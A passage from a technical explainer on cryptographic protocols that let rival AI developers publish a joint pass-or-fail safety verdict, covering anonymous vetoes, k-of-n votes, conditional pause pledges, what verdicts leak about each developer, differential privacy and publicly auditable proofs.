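|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret key | 3 | 5 | 7 | |
| Published key | 8 | 9 | 13 | |
| Combined key | 12 | 13 | 3 | |
| Second round, nobody objects | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Second round, D objects with exponent 4 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 6 |

The product is 1 in the fourth row because the exponents add up to zero. The exponent of A's combined key is −5 − 7, B's is 3 − 7 and D's is 3 + 5. Multiplying each exponent by that developer's own key gives −15 − 21, 15 − 35 and 21 + 35. The product of each pair of keys appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the terms cancel, and the same happens with any number of developers.

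D's random exponent breaks the cancellation unless D draws 7, which has a 1 in 11 chance here and a negligible chance in a group of realistic size. Two objections are equally unlikely to cancel each other.

To find out how D voted, an outsider would have to tell whether D's last number is its combined key raised to its secret key or to some other number. The Decision Diffie–Hellman assumption states that nobody can do this in a suitable large group. D's vote stays secret as long as at least one other developer keeps its key secret. If A and B pool their keys, they can calculate that D would have published 2 if it had passed, and so learn how it voted. If A and B both passed, however, they can already work out D's vote from the verdict.

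The protocol needs little computation. Apart from the proofs described next, each developer computes one power per round, however many developers take part. An earlier veto protocol by Felix Brandt needed six powers and four rounds. In an extended paper, *The Power of Anonymous Veto in Public Discussion* (2009), Hao and Zieliński argue that any veto protocol needs at least two rounds.

### Jamming and voting last

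Every number must come with a zero-knowledge proof that its publisher knows the exponent behind it. Without that proof in the first round, D could wait for B to publish 9 and then publish 18. Since 9 × 18 leaves a remainder of 1, A's combined key would be 1. Raising 1 to any power gives 1, so nobody would notice if A objected.

The second round needs the proof for a similar reason. Suppose B objects with exponent 3 and publishes 12. The numbers from A and B multiply to 13, so D, voting last, could publish 16 and bring the product back to 1. To prove that it knew the exponent, D would have to find the power of 3 that gives 16. That power is 6 here, but in a real group finding it would require solving the discrete logarithm problem.

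Hao and Zieliński suggest using Schnorr's signature as the proof. To prove that it knows the key 3 behind its published 8, A picks a random number, say 10, and publishes 2¹⁰ modulo 23, which is 12. A hash function turns these public values and A's place in the list into a number that A cannot choose, say 2. A then publishes 10 − 3 × 2 = 4. Anyone can check that 2⁴ × 8² is also 12 modulo 23. The random 10 hides the key, and including A's place in the hash stops another developer from copying the proof.

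These proofs do not stop D from checking, before it votes, whether anyone else has objected. If A has published 3 and B has published 4, D can multiply them by the 2 that it would publish after a pass. The product is 1, so D knows that the others passed and that its own vote will decide the result. If somebody else had already objected, an honest objection from D would not change the result. D is most tempted to hide its failure when it learns that it would be the only cause of a "no".

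Committing first removes this choice, as it did for the final shares in the flag protocol. Between the two rounds, each developer publishes a hash of its second-round number. The last developer to reveal its number can still quit early, but it can no longer change its vote. This adds a third round. *PriVeto*, by Bag, Azad and Hao, avoids the extra round by having each participant post an encrypted vote in the first round, with a proof that the vote is a 0 or a 1. The posted values then determine every number in the second round.

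*PriVeto* also prevents an objector from learning whether anyone else objected. Without this fix, D can object with 12, then replace the 12 with 2 in its own calculation. If the product is 1, nobody else objected. With an ideal trusted party, an objector would learn nothing about the others from a "no". Hao and Zieliński consider this leak minor because D learns only one bit, and not who else objected. It may matter more between competitors, because a developer that learns it was the only one to fail also learns that all its rivals are ready to proceed.

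### A veto without computational assumptions

The numbers on the noticeboard remain readable permanently, so if someone builds a quantum computer large enough to solve the discrete logarithm problem, they will be able to identify every objector in every past vote.

*Information-theoretic security without an honest majority* (Broadbent and Tapp, 2007) gives a veto protocol without this weakness. It also uses Chaum's coins, but the participants repeat the announcements many times. In each repetition, an objector tosses a private coin to decide whether to reverse its announcement. Two objectors, who would otherwise always cancel each other out, now produce an odd total half the time.

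A cheater who speaks later could still cancel an odd total. The participants therefore run the repetitions in several speaking orders, each with a different last speaker. When an objector speaks last, nobody can cancel its contribution. With s repetitions in each order, the chance of missing an objection is at most 1 in 2ˢ. Silence counts as an objection, so nobody can block the vote by refusing to speak.

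Four developers who choose 20 repetitions would need 80 rounds of announcements and would miss an objection less than once in a million votes. Each pair must share secret random bits beforehand. *Experimental implementation of secure anonymous protocols on an eight-user quantum network* (2020) reports a veto of this type, and by its formula 480 bits are enough for the whole group. Here too, the objector learns whether anyone else objected.

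This is the safer choice if developers want to keep an objector anonymous for decades. If a few years is enough, the two-round protocol is simpler because it requires no secret exchanges between rivals.

### Counting to k

Under a k-of-n rule, the developers have to count how many of them passed. *Anonymous voting by two-round public discussion* (Hao, Ryan and Zieliński, 2010) extends the veto protocol into a self-tallying vote, in which anyone can compute the count from the published ballots. The second-round numbers from the example, 3, 4 and 2, serve as masks. A developer that passed publishes its mask multiplied by 2, and a developer that failed publishes its mask unchanged. If A and B pass and D fails, they publish 6, 8 and 2. When these numbers are multiplied together, the masks cancel and leave 4, or 2², which shows that two developers passed. Each developer also has to prove that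 it multiplied its mask by 2 at most once.

Voting last is a greater advantage here, because the last voter sees the whole count before voting. A missing voter is also a bigger problem, because the other masks do not cancel without it. Khader and colleagues added a commitment round to address the first problem and a recovery round to address the second, according to *BVOT* (2020), a paper on voting in small groups. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) points out that the Open Vote Network, a blockchain version of the protocol, still assumes that nobody stalls. According to the thesis, the network keeps votes private even if only one voter is honest. That can be true only of the ballots, because all the other voters together can subtract their own votes from the published count and learn the honest voter's vote.

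Broadbent and Tapp also offer a vote that needs no computational assumption. Each supporter of an option reverses its announcement with probability 1/n, and the participants infer the number of supporters from how often the total is odd. With four developers, the total is odd 25% of the time for one supporter, 37.5% for two, 43.75% for three and about 46.9% for four. The developers would need thousands of repetitions to tell three supporters from four reliably. A single cheater can make the vote fail and may still learn something from it.

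All these votes publish the count, which is more than a k-of-n verdict requires. With MPC, the developers can reveal only whether the count reached k. The flag protocol already gives them shares of F, the number of failures. If at least three of four must pass, they multiply F by F − 1 and then by the secret random number r. The result is 0 if F is 0 or 1 and a random nonzero number if F is larger, so the developers learn whether at least three passed, but not whether it was three or four. Each additional failure the rule allows adds one multiplication.

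*How to Work with Honest but Curious Judges?* (2009) does the same for a majority vote using only public announcements. Five judges, for example, first compute encrypted versions of the winning counts 3, 4 and 5 and shuffle them so that nobody knows which is which. After the vote, they check whether the encrypted result is among the three. The number of rounds grows with the number of judges. *Privocracy* (Camponês, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) uses an enclave instead. The system runs a sensitive computer command only if enough people approve it. The enclave adds up the weighted votes and compares the total with the required number. A vote among 60 people took about 100 seconds.

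### Pledges that depend on others

A promise such as "I will pause if at least k others do" is also a k-of-n rule, but with a threshold of k + 1, because the promiser counts too. Anthropic expects it would slow down if its leading rivals verifiably did the same, which is a looser version that depends on particular rivals.

The calculation is more complicated when developers set different conditions. Suppose A will pause if at least one other developer does, B if at least two others do, and C if at least three others do, while D refuses. C drops out because only two others are willing. B then drops out because only A is left, and A drops out because no one else remains. If C had required two others instead of three, A, B and C would all have paused. A joint procedure can find the largest group that can pause together by starting with every willing developer and repeatedly removing those whose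 conditions fail. The pledge should require this group to pause, because all three conditions would also be satisfied if nobody paused.

In 2026 a project proposal applied the idea to individual researchers. They would promise to leave their work on AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough of their peers at the leading companies promised the same. A website would show how many had signed at each company, with letters in place of the companies' names. The proposal is at an early stage. Its author wanted to survey researchers first, was looking for somebody else to run the scheme, and had no risk-free way to confirm that a signatory worked at one of the companies.

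The running count is meant to show the public how many researchers are willing to walk out, even if the walkout never happens, and to warn signatories when the required number is close. It could backfire, since a count that stays low for months suggests that few researchers care. An MPC protocol could hide the count until it reached the required number and only then release the names. Others would need the names to check who had actually stopped work.

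*Threshold Disclosure in Collective Decisions* (Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht, 2026) proposes a similar scheme for voting, in which each voter chooses a threshold that determines whether and when their vote becomes public. In an experiment at UC Berkeley, where participants voted on a question about transgender women in women's sports, public voting nearly doubled abstention. Researchers who fear for their jobs may avoid a public pledge for similar reasons, although a single vote on a divisive social question is weak evidence about a career decision.

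### A noisy test and a strict rule

Under a veto rule, the chance of a wrong "no" grows with the number of developers. Suppose six developers each have a model with a true pass rate of 82%, and the bar is 80%. Each model is tested on 400 items, so it must pass 320. The standard error of the measured rate is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 400), or about 1.9 percentage points, so a model whose true rate is only two points above the bar can easily fall short. By the exact binomial calculation, each developer reaches the bar with probability 0.865, and all six do so only about 42% of the time, so the group would get a "no" more often than a "yes" even though every model deserves to pass.

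A five-of-six rule would raise their chance to 81%, but it would also let the group pass with one clearly unsafe developer. If one of the six had a true rate of 70%, it would almost certainly fail, but the verdict would still be "yes" 48% of the time, because that is how often the other five would all pass.

The developers could combine a veto with k-of-n voting. Llorente-Saguer, Bouton and Malherbe (2016), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, prefer majority rules with veto power to unanimity. For a safety test, a narrow failure could count as one vote against, and a result below 76% as a veto.

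| Rule | Chance of "yes" if all six have a true rate of 82% | Chance of "yes" if one has a true rate of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| All six must reach 80% | 42% | Practically zero |
| At least five must reach 80% | 81% | 48% |
| At least five must reach 80% and none may be below 76% | 81% | Less than 1% |

The combined rule does better on these numbers, but the public could no longer conclude that every developer measured at least 80%. If the developers want to make that claim, they should keep the veto and improve the test. With 1,600 items instead of 400, all six would pass about 90% of the time. Models with a true rate of 84% would do about as well on the original 400 items. These figures assume that the test items are independent and that one developer's luck does not affect another's. If a few badly written questions lower every model's score, the failures will tend to coincide.

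### Who should be able to say no

An anonymous veto hides who objected, which protects an honest developer that failed but also a dishonest one that passed. The protocol proves that somebody objected but not that the objector had a valid reason, so if a "no" makes everyone wait, a developer that has fallen behind can object every month to hold back its rivals.

The parliament of Poland-Lithuania had this problem with the *liberum veto*, which allowed a single member to openly block its decisions. The historian Zofia Zielińska recounts in *Jak liberum veto „wygórowało” w Rzeczypospolitej* that by the 18th century Russia, with Prussia's help, was protecting this right because it wanted the sessions to fail and reforms to stop. An outside power that wants to paralyse a group under a veto rule needs to influence only one member, and if the veto is anonymous, the others cannot find out which one.

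Developers could require an objector to prove in zero knowledge that it holds a signed score below the threshold, if a trustworthy evaluator signs the scores. They could also allow audits of selected votes, as *Privocracy* does, though this reduces anonymity somewhat. A simpler remedy is to limit the effect of an objection. If a "no" leads to a retest of every developer under outside supervision, a false objection delays the group by some weeks but cannot block it indefinitely.

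Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss the same question for states in *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees. In their proposal, AI chips carry a security processor that can enforce rules, for instance by preventing the training of a very large model that has not passed safety checks. New rules take effect only if all members of a small set of approvers, mostly major states or blocs, sign them. Any approver can therefore block a change, which makes it hard for a few governments to turn the rules against a rival.

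But a veto over new restrictions has the opposite effect to a veto in a safety vote. In a safety vote, one failing developer can block the joint "yes", so the group has to wait for its weakest member. On the chips, one approver can block a new restriction, and Aarne and Petrie expect the most risk-tolerant approver to set the level of caution for everyone. Whether a veto makes AI safer therefore depends on what happens when the parties disagree.

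A k-of-n rule for the chips would prevent one state from blocking a necessary restriction. It would also let the other states act together against that state, for example by slowing down the type of chip it uses most. To block a change alone, a state needs more than n − k votes, and Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on that many. They see one reason states might accept fewer: a state that does not know whether it will be outvoted may welcome a check on the most powerful states.

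The veto becomes more dangerous if rules expire. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each set of rules last perhaps three months, after which the chips lock unless their owners install an update. This keeps everyone on the current rules, but an approver could threaten to shut down the world's AI chips by refusing to sign the update. The threat would be worst from a state that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. Aarne and Petrie propose letting some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the old rules. With three approvers, two could still pressure the third.

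They also consider accepting the shutdown power, on the grounds that AI development could endanger everybody and should have the consent of all major parties. This would be easier to accept if, when a set of rules expired, only research and development stopped, while chips that run existing AI services continued under a fixed set of basic rules. Developers could likewise let a "no" delay new models without switching off those already in use, unless the failed test was of a model in use.

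## Proofs and calculations: what the verdict reveals about each developer

A security proof covers the messages that the developers exchange, but not the verdict, which they intend to reveal. *Two and Three-Party Digital Goods Auctions* (Ah-Fat and Huth, 2020) states that the output of any sensible secure computation gives away some information about the private inputs. An output that gave away nothing would be the same whatever the developers entered, so nobody would need to compute it. This leakage would remain even if an ideal trusted party computed the verdict, so it depends on the rule the developers choose and how often they apply it.

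### What each party learns from one verdict

If the verdict is "yes", everyone learns that every score is at least 80. This reveals all four failure flags, but nobody can tell whether A scored 80 or 100. The developers accept this disclosure when they agree to publish a verdict.

What a developer learns from a "no" depends on its own result. A passed, so it learns that at least one of B, C and D failed. D, the only one that failed, learns nothing, because its own flag would have produced a "no" whatever the others entered.

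*McFIL* (Zinkus, Cao and Green, 2023) shows how an output can reveal a private input. Two parties each enter 0 or 1, and the output is 1 only if both entered 1. A party that enters 1 learns the other's input, while a party that enters 0 learns nothing. If 1 means "passed", the output is a safety verdict for two developers, and it cannot guarantee privacy because a developer that passes always learns whether the other passed.

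The example also shows that a failing developer can learn more by lying. If D enters a pass, it learns from the verdict whether all its rivals passed.

Broadbent and Tapp proved in the privacy lemma for their veto protocol that any group of colluders learns at most what they could have learned if all of them had entered 0, or "no objection". In this protocol, colluders almost always learn this much, even if they object. *Secure Anonymous Conferencing in Quantum Networks* (2021) uses this to let a person who wants to send an anonymous message detect whether someone else wants to send one at the same time.

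Developers who enter 0 learn whether any of the others failed. If A does this alone, it learns whether at least one of B, C and D failed. If A, B and C collude, they learn whether D failed. No protocol can prevent this. In their security proof for PriVeto, Bag and colleagues let an attacker control all but one of the participants, provided that at least one of the attacker's participants objects. Without that condition, the output would equal the remaining participant's input.

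### How a "no" shifts suspicion

Suppose that each of the four developers has a 20% chance of failing, independently of the others. Before the verdict, A gives D a 20% chance of having failed. A passed, so the verdict is "no" whenever at least one of the three rivals fails, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. D's failure would always produce a "no", so A's new estimate for D is

0.2 / 0.488 ≈ 41%.

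The estimates for B and C also rise to 41%. An outsider, who does not know that A passed, has to consider all four developers and estimates 34% for each. If A and B collude and both passed, their estimate for each of the other two is 56%.

These figures assume that A knows nothing else about its rivals. If A already considered D the weakest, with a 40% chance of failing against 10% for B and C, a "no" would raise its estimate for D to 78% and those for B and C to 19%. A "no" therefore casts more suspicion on a developer with a poor reputation than on the others, even if that developer passed. The estimates would also change if failures tended to coincide, for instance because of a flawed test question.

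A larger group gives a failing developer more cover, as the same formula shows for groups of other sizes.

| Developers in the group | A's estimate for each rival after a "no", if it was 20% before | The same, if it was 2% before | Chance that all pass, if each fails with 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| 3 | 56% | 51% | 51% |
| 4 | 41% | 34% | 41% |
| 6 | 30% | 21% | 26% |
| 12 | 22% | 10% | 7% |

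In the group of twelve with a 20% failure rate, a "no" barely changes A's estimate of the chance that each rival failed, because A expected a "no" anyway. The large group therefore protects rivals' privacy partly because the verdict is nearly useless. When failures are rare, a "no" is surprising, and A's estimate for each rival rises fivefold even in a group of twelve.

### Counts, averages and rankings

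The developers could publish an output more informative than one bit. In the example with scores of 91, 84, 88 and 79, A and D could draw the following conclusions from each output.

| Output | Published result | What A (91) can work out | What D (79) can work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto verdict | "No" | Someone else failed; 41% for each rival | Nothing |
| Three-of-four verdict | "Yes" | At most one rival failed; 14% for each | All its rivals passed |
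| Number of failures | 1 | Exactly one rival failed; 33% for each | All its rivals passed |
| Average score | 85.5 | The rivals' scores add up to 251, so none is below 51 | The rivals' scores add up to 263, so none is below 63 |
| Ranking | A, C, B, D | Every rival is below 91, and D is last | All its rivals passed |

In this example, the count makes A less suspicious of each rival than the veto verdict does, because it rules out two or three failures. A fair comparison of the outputs averages over all possible results. It can be made in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If each rival has a 20% chance of failing, A starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether a given rival failed. On average, the veto verdict removes 0.25 bits of this if A passed and nothing if A failed. A count removes 0.28 bits whether or not A passed. A three-of-four verdict removes only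 0.10 bits if A passed but 0.25 if A failed, because a failing developer sees a "yes" only when all its rivals passed.

So of the three verdicts, the veto verdict reveals the least about the others to a developer that failed. That may matter, because such a developer has the most to gain from knowing whether its rivals are ready to go ahead.

An average does not show whether everyone passed. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, by Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), measures what an average reveals, using the example of a study of the gender pay gap in Boston. The designers of that study had advised at least five contributors but had not calculated how much protection this gave. Baccarini and colleagues divide the participants into attackers, targets and spectators, who are neither. If all inputs follow the same normal distribution, an average with one target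 and n spectators removes

½ log₂((n + 1) / n)

bits of the attacker's uncertainty about the target. With four developers, one attacker and one target, there are two spectators and the loss is 0.29 bits. If A expected D's score to be 85, give or take 5, its margin would shrink to about 4. With no spectators the attacker learns the score exactly.

The formula does not contain the attacker's own input because a participant can always subtract its own number from a total, so it learns the same amount whatever it entered. Lying therefore doesn't let a developer learn more from an average or a count, though it can let a failing developer learn more from a veto verdict.

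For salary data, Baccarini and colleagues recommend at least 6 participants outside the attacker's control to keep the loss below 5% of the original uncertainty, and 25 to keep it below 1%. Even if all twelve developers with published safety policies took part, there would be too few to meet the 1% limit. In some of the calculations, numbers near the middle of the range were also better protected than extreme ones, so a developer with an unusually low score might have less protection.

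A ranking is the worst choice because it attaches names to the results. By itself, it does not show whether anyone failed, but if the developers publish it alongside a "no", everybody knows that D failed, because D scored lowest.

### Several verdicts on the same scores

One verdict reveals at most one bit of information about the scores. If the developers rerun the procedure with the same scores and different thresholds, they can narrow down the lowest score in the group, halving the range of possible values each time.

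| Run | Bar | Verdict | Possible range of the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Yes | 50–100 |
| 2 | 75 | Yes | 75–100 |
| 3 | 88 | No | 75–87 |
| 4 | 81 | No | 75–80 |
| 5 | 78 | Yes | 78–80 |
| 6 | 79 | Yes | 79–80 |
| 7 | 80 | No | 79 |

Seven runs are always enough to find the lowest score on a scale from 0 to 100, because there are 101 possible scores and seven yes-or-no verdicts can distinguish up to 2⁷, or 128. The runs do not reveal which developer scored 79, but D recognises its own score and learns that no rival scored lower.

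Zinkus and colleagues wrote software that finds such attacks automatically from a description of the function. At each step it looks for an input that will rule out a large share of the candidate secrets, whatever the answer. For Yao's millionaires it found something close to this halving method, which uncovers a fortune stored as a 32-bit number in about 32 runs. Developers could use such a tool to examine a proposed rule before they agree to it. The software considers only one step ahead, so there may be a better attack than the one it finds.

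In the flag protocol, no developer can change the bar on its own, because they all compare their scores with the same public number. Changes to the bar can still narrow down the lowest score by accident. If an agreement raises the bar from 70 to 75 and then to 80 while the same models remain in use, and the verdicts are "yes", "yes" and "no", the lowest score is between 75 and 79. Developers that belong to two agreements with different bars reveal the same kind of information.

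A secret bar is riskier because the regulator could change it between runs and carry out the whole search while the developers believe they are repeating a routine check. The regulator should therefore publish a commitment to its bar beforehand, so that the developers can see that it stays the same.

Repeating the check with different developers reveals more than repeating it with a different threshold, because it can single out one developer. If A, B, C and D get a "no" and A, B and C then get a "yes" at the same threshold, everyone knows that D failed. Publishing the group's average with and without D would reveal D's exact score. The four scores add up to 342 and the first three add up to 263, so D scored 79.

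Under the rule for early exits, if a developer quits, the others repeat the calculation without it. This avoids the problem only if D leaves before the first verdict is public, because the others then have nothing to compare the second verdict with. If D leaves after a published "no", repeating the calculation exposes D.

*Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) studies this leak in federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and a server sees only the sum of their contributions. Each round is secure on its own, but the participants change from round to round. The server can often use the different sums to solve for the individual contributions, even if no two rounds differ by a single participant. For example, three runs among the developers might show that A and B have 175 points together, B and C 172, and A and C 179. These totals add up to 526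 and count each developer twice, so all three together have 263 points. Subtracting each pair's total from 263 gives 91 for A, 84 for B and 88 for C. When the server picks participants at random and their contributions stay the same, it can recover every individual contribution after a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of users.

Veto verdicts allow a similar deduction. If developers A, B, C and D get a "no" as a group, but A and B get a "yes" as a pair and so do A and C, then D must have failed. A ban on runs that differ by one member would not have prevented this.

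Leaving the group does not protect a developer either. Baccarini and colleagues point out that later averages still reveal information about a former participant's old input as long as the others' inputs stay the same.

An outsider can also use the timing of a verdict to infer which developer failed. Suppose the group has published a "yes" every month, D releases a new model, and the next verdict is "no". If a new model has a 20% chance of failing and each of the three unchanged models has a 2% chance of failing its retest, there is an 81% chance that D failed. If all four developers had released new models that month, each with a 20% chance of failing, the chance that D failed would be 34%.

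### Rules that limit the leak

The simplest defence is a fixed bar and a fixed schedule, for example one verdict each quarter. This prevents a search for the lowest score and stops anyone from calling for a run just after a rival's release. But if researchers discover that models above the bar are still dangerous, the developers must either wait or raise the bar early and reveal more about the old scores. They can avoid most of this leak by changing the bar only when new models replace the old ones. Baccarini and colleagues likewise do not count a calculation as a repeat if the inputs have changed significantly.

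A cap on the number of runs makes a search for the lowest score less likely to succeed, but a lucky guess could still find it. Three verdicts can produce at most eight sequences of answers, so nobody can choose three thresholds that are certain to narrow the 101 possible values for the lowest score to fewer than 13. But two verdicts, a "yes" at 79 and a "no" at 80, would show that the lowest score is exactly 79. The cap also has to cover every agreement that a developer joins, and it may prevent a developer that has fixed its model from quickly showing that it now meets the threshold. An exception for new scores would help that developer, but the others' unchanged scores would then be tested again.

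The group can also require a minimum number of members. Four is the smallest group that keeps A's estimate for each rival below 50% in the examples above, but that protection is lost if two members collude. Adding members makes each one's result harder to infer, but under a veto rule it also makes a wrong "no" more likely.

Membership rules should prevent one developer from joining or leaving alone. In federated learning, So and colleagues ensure that the server can isolate only sums over at least a chosen number of users, such as two, however many rounds it observes. One simple way to do this is to put users into fixed groups that take part together or not at all. If C and D could leave only as a pair, a change from "no" to "yes" after they left would show that at least one of them had failed, but not which one. Such restrictions reduce the number of participants per round in federated learning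 and slow training. Among the developers, they would force C to leave an agreement it supports if D wanted to go. For averages, Baccarini and colleagues recommend replacing about half of the participants between two runs. A participant then loses only about 30% as much privacy in the second run as in the first, but there are too few leading developers to replace half of them.

Delaying publication makes it harder to link a verdict to a particular release. If the group waits until several members have released new models and publishes a single verdict for all of them, a failure no longer casts suspicion on just one developer. But in the meantime, people may be using an unsafe model without knowing that anyone failed.

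The group could also restrict who sees the details. *Kryvos*, a paper on electronic voting, notes that in real elections the authorities often learn the full count but publish only the final result, such as the winner. This has usually meant that the public can't verify the result, and the paper proposes a system that lets them. A regulator could similarly learn which developer failed, and act against D directly, while the public sees only a "no". But this again requires a body that all the developers trust with their results.

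### Adding noise

Statistical agencies often protect individuals by slightly altering the numbers they publish. *Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (Ah-Fat and Huth, 2018) applies this idea to MPC and weighs the privacy gained by distorting the output against the accuracy lost. An average of 85.5 is still useful if it is changed to 85 or 86, but a verdict can only be yes or no, so any distortion makes it wrong.

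The standard form of this protection is differential privacy, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset. A randomised procedure M satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two sets of inputs x and x′ that differ in one party's input, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

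With ε = 1, any result is at most e (about 2.7) times as likely if D failed as if D passed. An observer who gave D a 20% chance of failing can therefore raise that estimate to at most about 40%, which is hardly better than the 41% after an ordinary "no". But this limit holds even if A, B and C pool everything they know, whereas an ordinary verdict would then reveal whether D passed.

To achieve ε = 1 for the number of failures, the developers can add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero. They would have to generate the noise jointly, since anyone who knew it could subtract it. Its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.4. That error is trivial for a count of ten thousand patients in a medical study, but the developers' count only ranges from 0 to 4. If they announced "yes" whenever the noisy count was below one half, they would give the wrong answer 30%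 of the time, both when everyone had passed and when exactly one developer had failed.

In the alternative called randomised response, each developer randomises its own flag before entering it. With ε = 1, it enters the true flag with 73% probability and the opposite flag otherwise. The developers do not need to generate noise jointly, but the standard deviation of the estimated count rises to 1.9.

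Choosing the noise differently would not help much. With ε = 1, any yes-or-no verdict must be wrong at least 27% of the time either when every developer has passed or when exactly one has failed. To bring both error rates down to 1%, the developers would need an ε of about 4.6. A "no" could then raise an observer's estimate of the chance that D failed from 20% to 96%, if the observer knew that the others had passed. A veto rule makes the verdict depend on a single developer, and differential privacy limits that dependence. The University of Washington's *Lecture 26 differential privacy* lists as one of the method's challenges that it hides the contribution of small groups by design, and in a safety verdict that group would be the one developer with an unsafe model.

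Repetition makes the conflict worse because the values of ε add up. After twelve monthly runs with fresh noise and unchanged flags, an observer could average the noisy counts and reduce the noise's standard deviation from 1.4 to 0.4. To keep the total at ε = 1 over the year, the developers would have to use ε = 1/12 each month, which would raise the standard deviation to 17 on a count that cannot exceed four.

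## Proofs that outsiders can check

Regulators, the public and developers deciding whether to join the agreement may rely on the verdict even though they took no part in computing it. They have no good reason to take the word of A, B, C and D, who are rivals but would all like the verdict to be "yes".

The messages from the flag protocol would not prove the verdict to outsiders. When the verdict is "yes", the last four messages are numbers that add up to 0 modulo 101. Anyone can write down four such numbers, for instance 40, 12, 77 and 73, and then invent earlier messages to match. The developers could also run the protocol properly with false flags. Its guarantees protect honest participants from dishonest ones, so they do not protect outsiders if the whole group colludes. *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (Bontekoe, Karastoyanova and Turkmen, 2023) compares 37 schemes that try to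 solve this problem. It notes that methods such as MPC often guarantee neither that the data are authentic nor that anyone can verify the result.

Outsiders can check the verdict if the developers post commitments to their inputs on a public board, along with zero-knowledge proofs that the verdict follows from those inputs. Everyone has to see the same board, and nobody should be able to edit it unnoticed. If each entry contains a hash of the one before it, an altered entry will no longer match the hash in the next entry.

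### A signed commitment for each score

In the simplest method, an evaluator measures each score and each developer proves on its own that its score meets the threshold, so the developers need no joint calculation.

The evaluator hides the score in a Pedersen commitment,

C = vG + uH,

where v is the score, u is a random number, and G and H are public points on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. The formula also works with powers, like those in the two-round veto, and is then C = gᵛ × hᵘ. For a small example, take g = 8 and h = 36 and count modulo 607. The powers of 8 repeat after 101 steps, so exponents count modulo 101, like the shares in the flag protocol. If A's score is 91 and u is 4, the commitment is 8⁹¹ × 36⁴, which is 480.

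Nobody can work out the score from 480 alone, because every possible score gives 480 with some value of u. For example, 8⁷⁹ × 36⁹⁵ is also 480. A developer that had scored 79 could therefore claim 91 if it could find the value of u that goes with 91, which is 4. To find it, the developer would have to know which power of 8 gives 36. In this small group a reader can find by trial that it is the 19th, but in a large group this is the discrete logarithm problem. *A Survey on Zero Knowledge Range Proofs and Applications* (2019) calls a commitment binding if it is hard to open to a different value once it is public. This commitment is binding only if nobody knows which power of g gives h, so g and h have to be chosen in a way that rules this out, for example by hashing a public phrase.

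With these commitments, A can prove that it passed:

1. The evaluator tests A's model, computes the commitment, and signs it together with A's name, the model, the version of the test and the date. It gives A the score and u.
2. Anyone can divide 480 by 8⁸⁰, which is 93. The result, 573, is a commitment to 91 − 80 = 11, A's margin above the bar.
3. A posts a range proof, which is a zero-knowledge proof that a committed number lies in a certain range, in this case from 0 to 31.
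4. Outsiders check the evaluator's signature and the range proof.

A basic range proof works on binary digits. A writes its margin of 11 as 01011, commits to each digit separately, and proves that each is 0 or 1 without revealing which. A chooses the random numbers for the digit commitments so that anyone can combine the five commitments with the weights 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 and check that the result is 573. D cannot produce such a proof, because its margin of −1 equals 100 modulo 101 and five digits only reach 31. D could cheat if the proof allowed seven digits, which reach 127. Real groups avoid this because their exponents are taken modulo an enormous prime, which turns −1 into a number far outside the range.

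*Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2017) made range proofs much shorter. A proof about a number with n binary digits contains 2 log₂(n) + 9 elements, so doubling the number of digits adds only two elements. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) measured such proofs in a system where one AI agent shows another that a client's order is within a limit without disclosing the amount. A proof about a 32-digit binary number was 608 bytes long and took about 6 milliseconds to make and 1 to check.

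The developers could copy two precautions from this system. First, each proof applies only to the request that prompted it and to one version of the rule, so nobody can reuse it. Without this precaution, D could post last quarter's proof after its new model had failed. Second, a separate governance team sets the limits, because an agent that set its own limit could choose a very loose one. Outsiders should likewise take the threshold from the published agreement, not from the developer's proof.

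Separate range proofs reveal who failed, because A, B and C can post one and D cannot. This matters only when the verdict is "no", since a "yes" already tells everyone that each developer passed. The developers could therefore run the flag protocol in private first and post their range proofs only if the verdict is "yes". A developer that had entered a false pass would then be unable to post its proof. If the verdict is "no", the developers would announce it without evidence, and D would not be identified.

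Under this arrangement, outsiders could check every "yes" but would have to take a "no" on trust. That may be good enough for a regulator that mainly fears unsafe models, because developers rarely gain from falsely reporting failure. The arrangement does not help if one developer falsely reports failure to hold back its rivals, or if all of them want an excuse to delay.

### Auditing the calculation

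To check a "no" without learning who failed, outsiders need evidence about the calculation itself. *Publicly Auditable Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Baum, Damgård and Orlandi, 2014) describes a version of SPDZ that produces this evidence. SPDZ is an MPC protocol that uses additive shares with secret tags. In this version, anyone with the transcript can check the output, even if every party in the computation was corrupt.

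The flag protocol can serve to show how such an audit works, because multiplying Pedersen commitments adds the numbers inside them.

1. Each developer posts a commitment to its flag and proves that the flag agrees with its signed score.
2. The developers post commitments to the secret multiplier r and to the Beaver triple a, b and c, with evidence that c is the product of a and b.
3. They run the protocol and post every number they open, such as the differences d = r − a and e = F − b, together with the random numbers that open the matching commitments.
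4. An outsider multiplies the four flag commitments, which gives a commitment to F, the number of failures, and checks d and e against the board.
5. The outsider then repeats the formula rF = de + db + ea + c on the commitments. If C(b) is the commitment to b, and so on, the result is

C(rF) = gᵈᵉ × C(b)ᵈ × C(a)ᵉ × C(c).

6. The developers open this last commitment. If it contains 0, the verdict is "yes".

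The outsider never sees a flag, but the developers cannot announce a verdict that contradicts the flags they committed to. They also have to post the check that r is not 0, because otherwise four colluding developers could agree on r = 0 and get a "yes" whatever their flags were.

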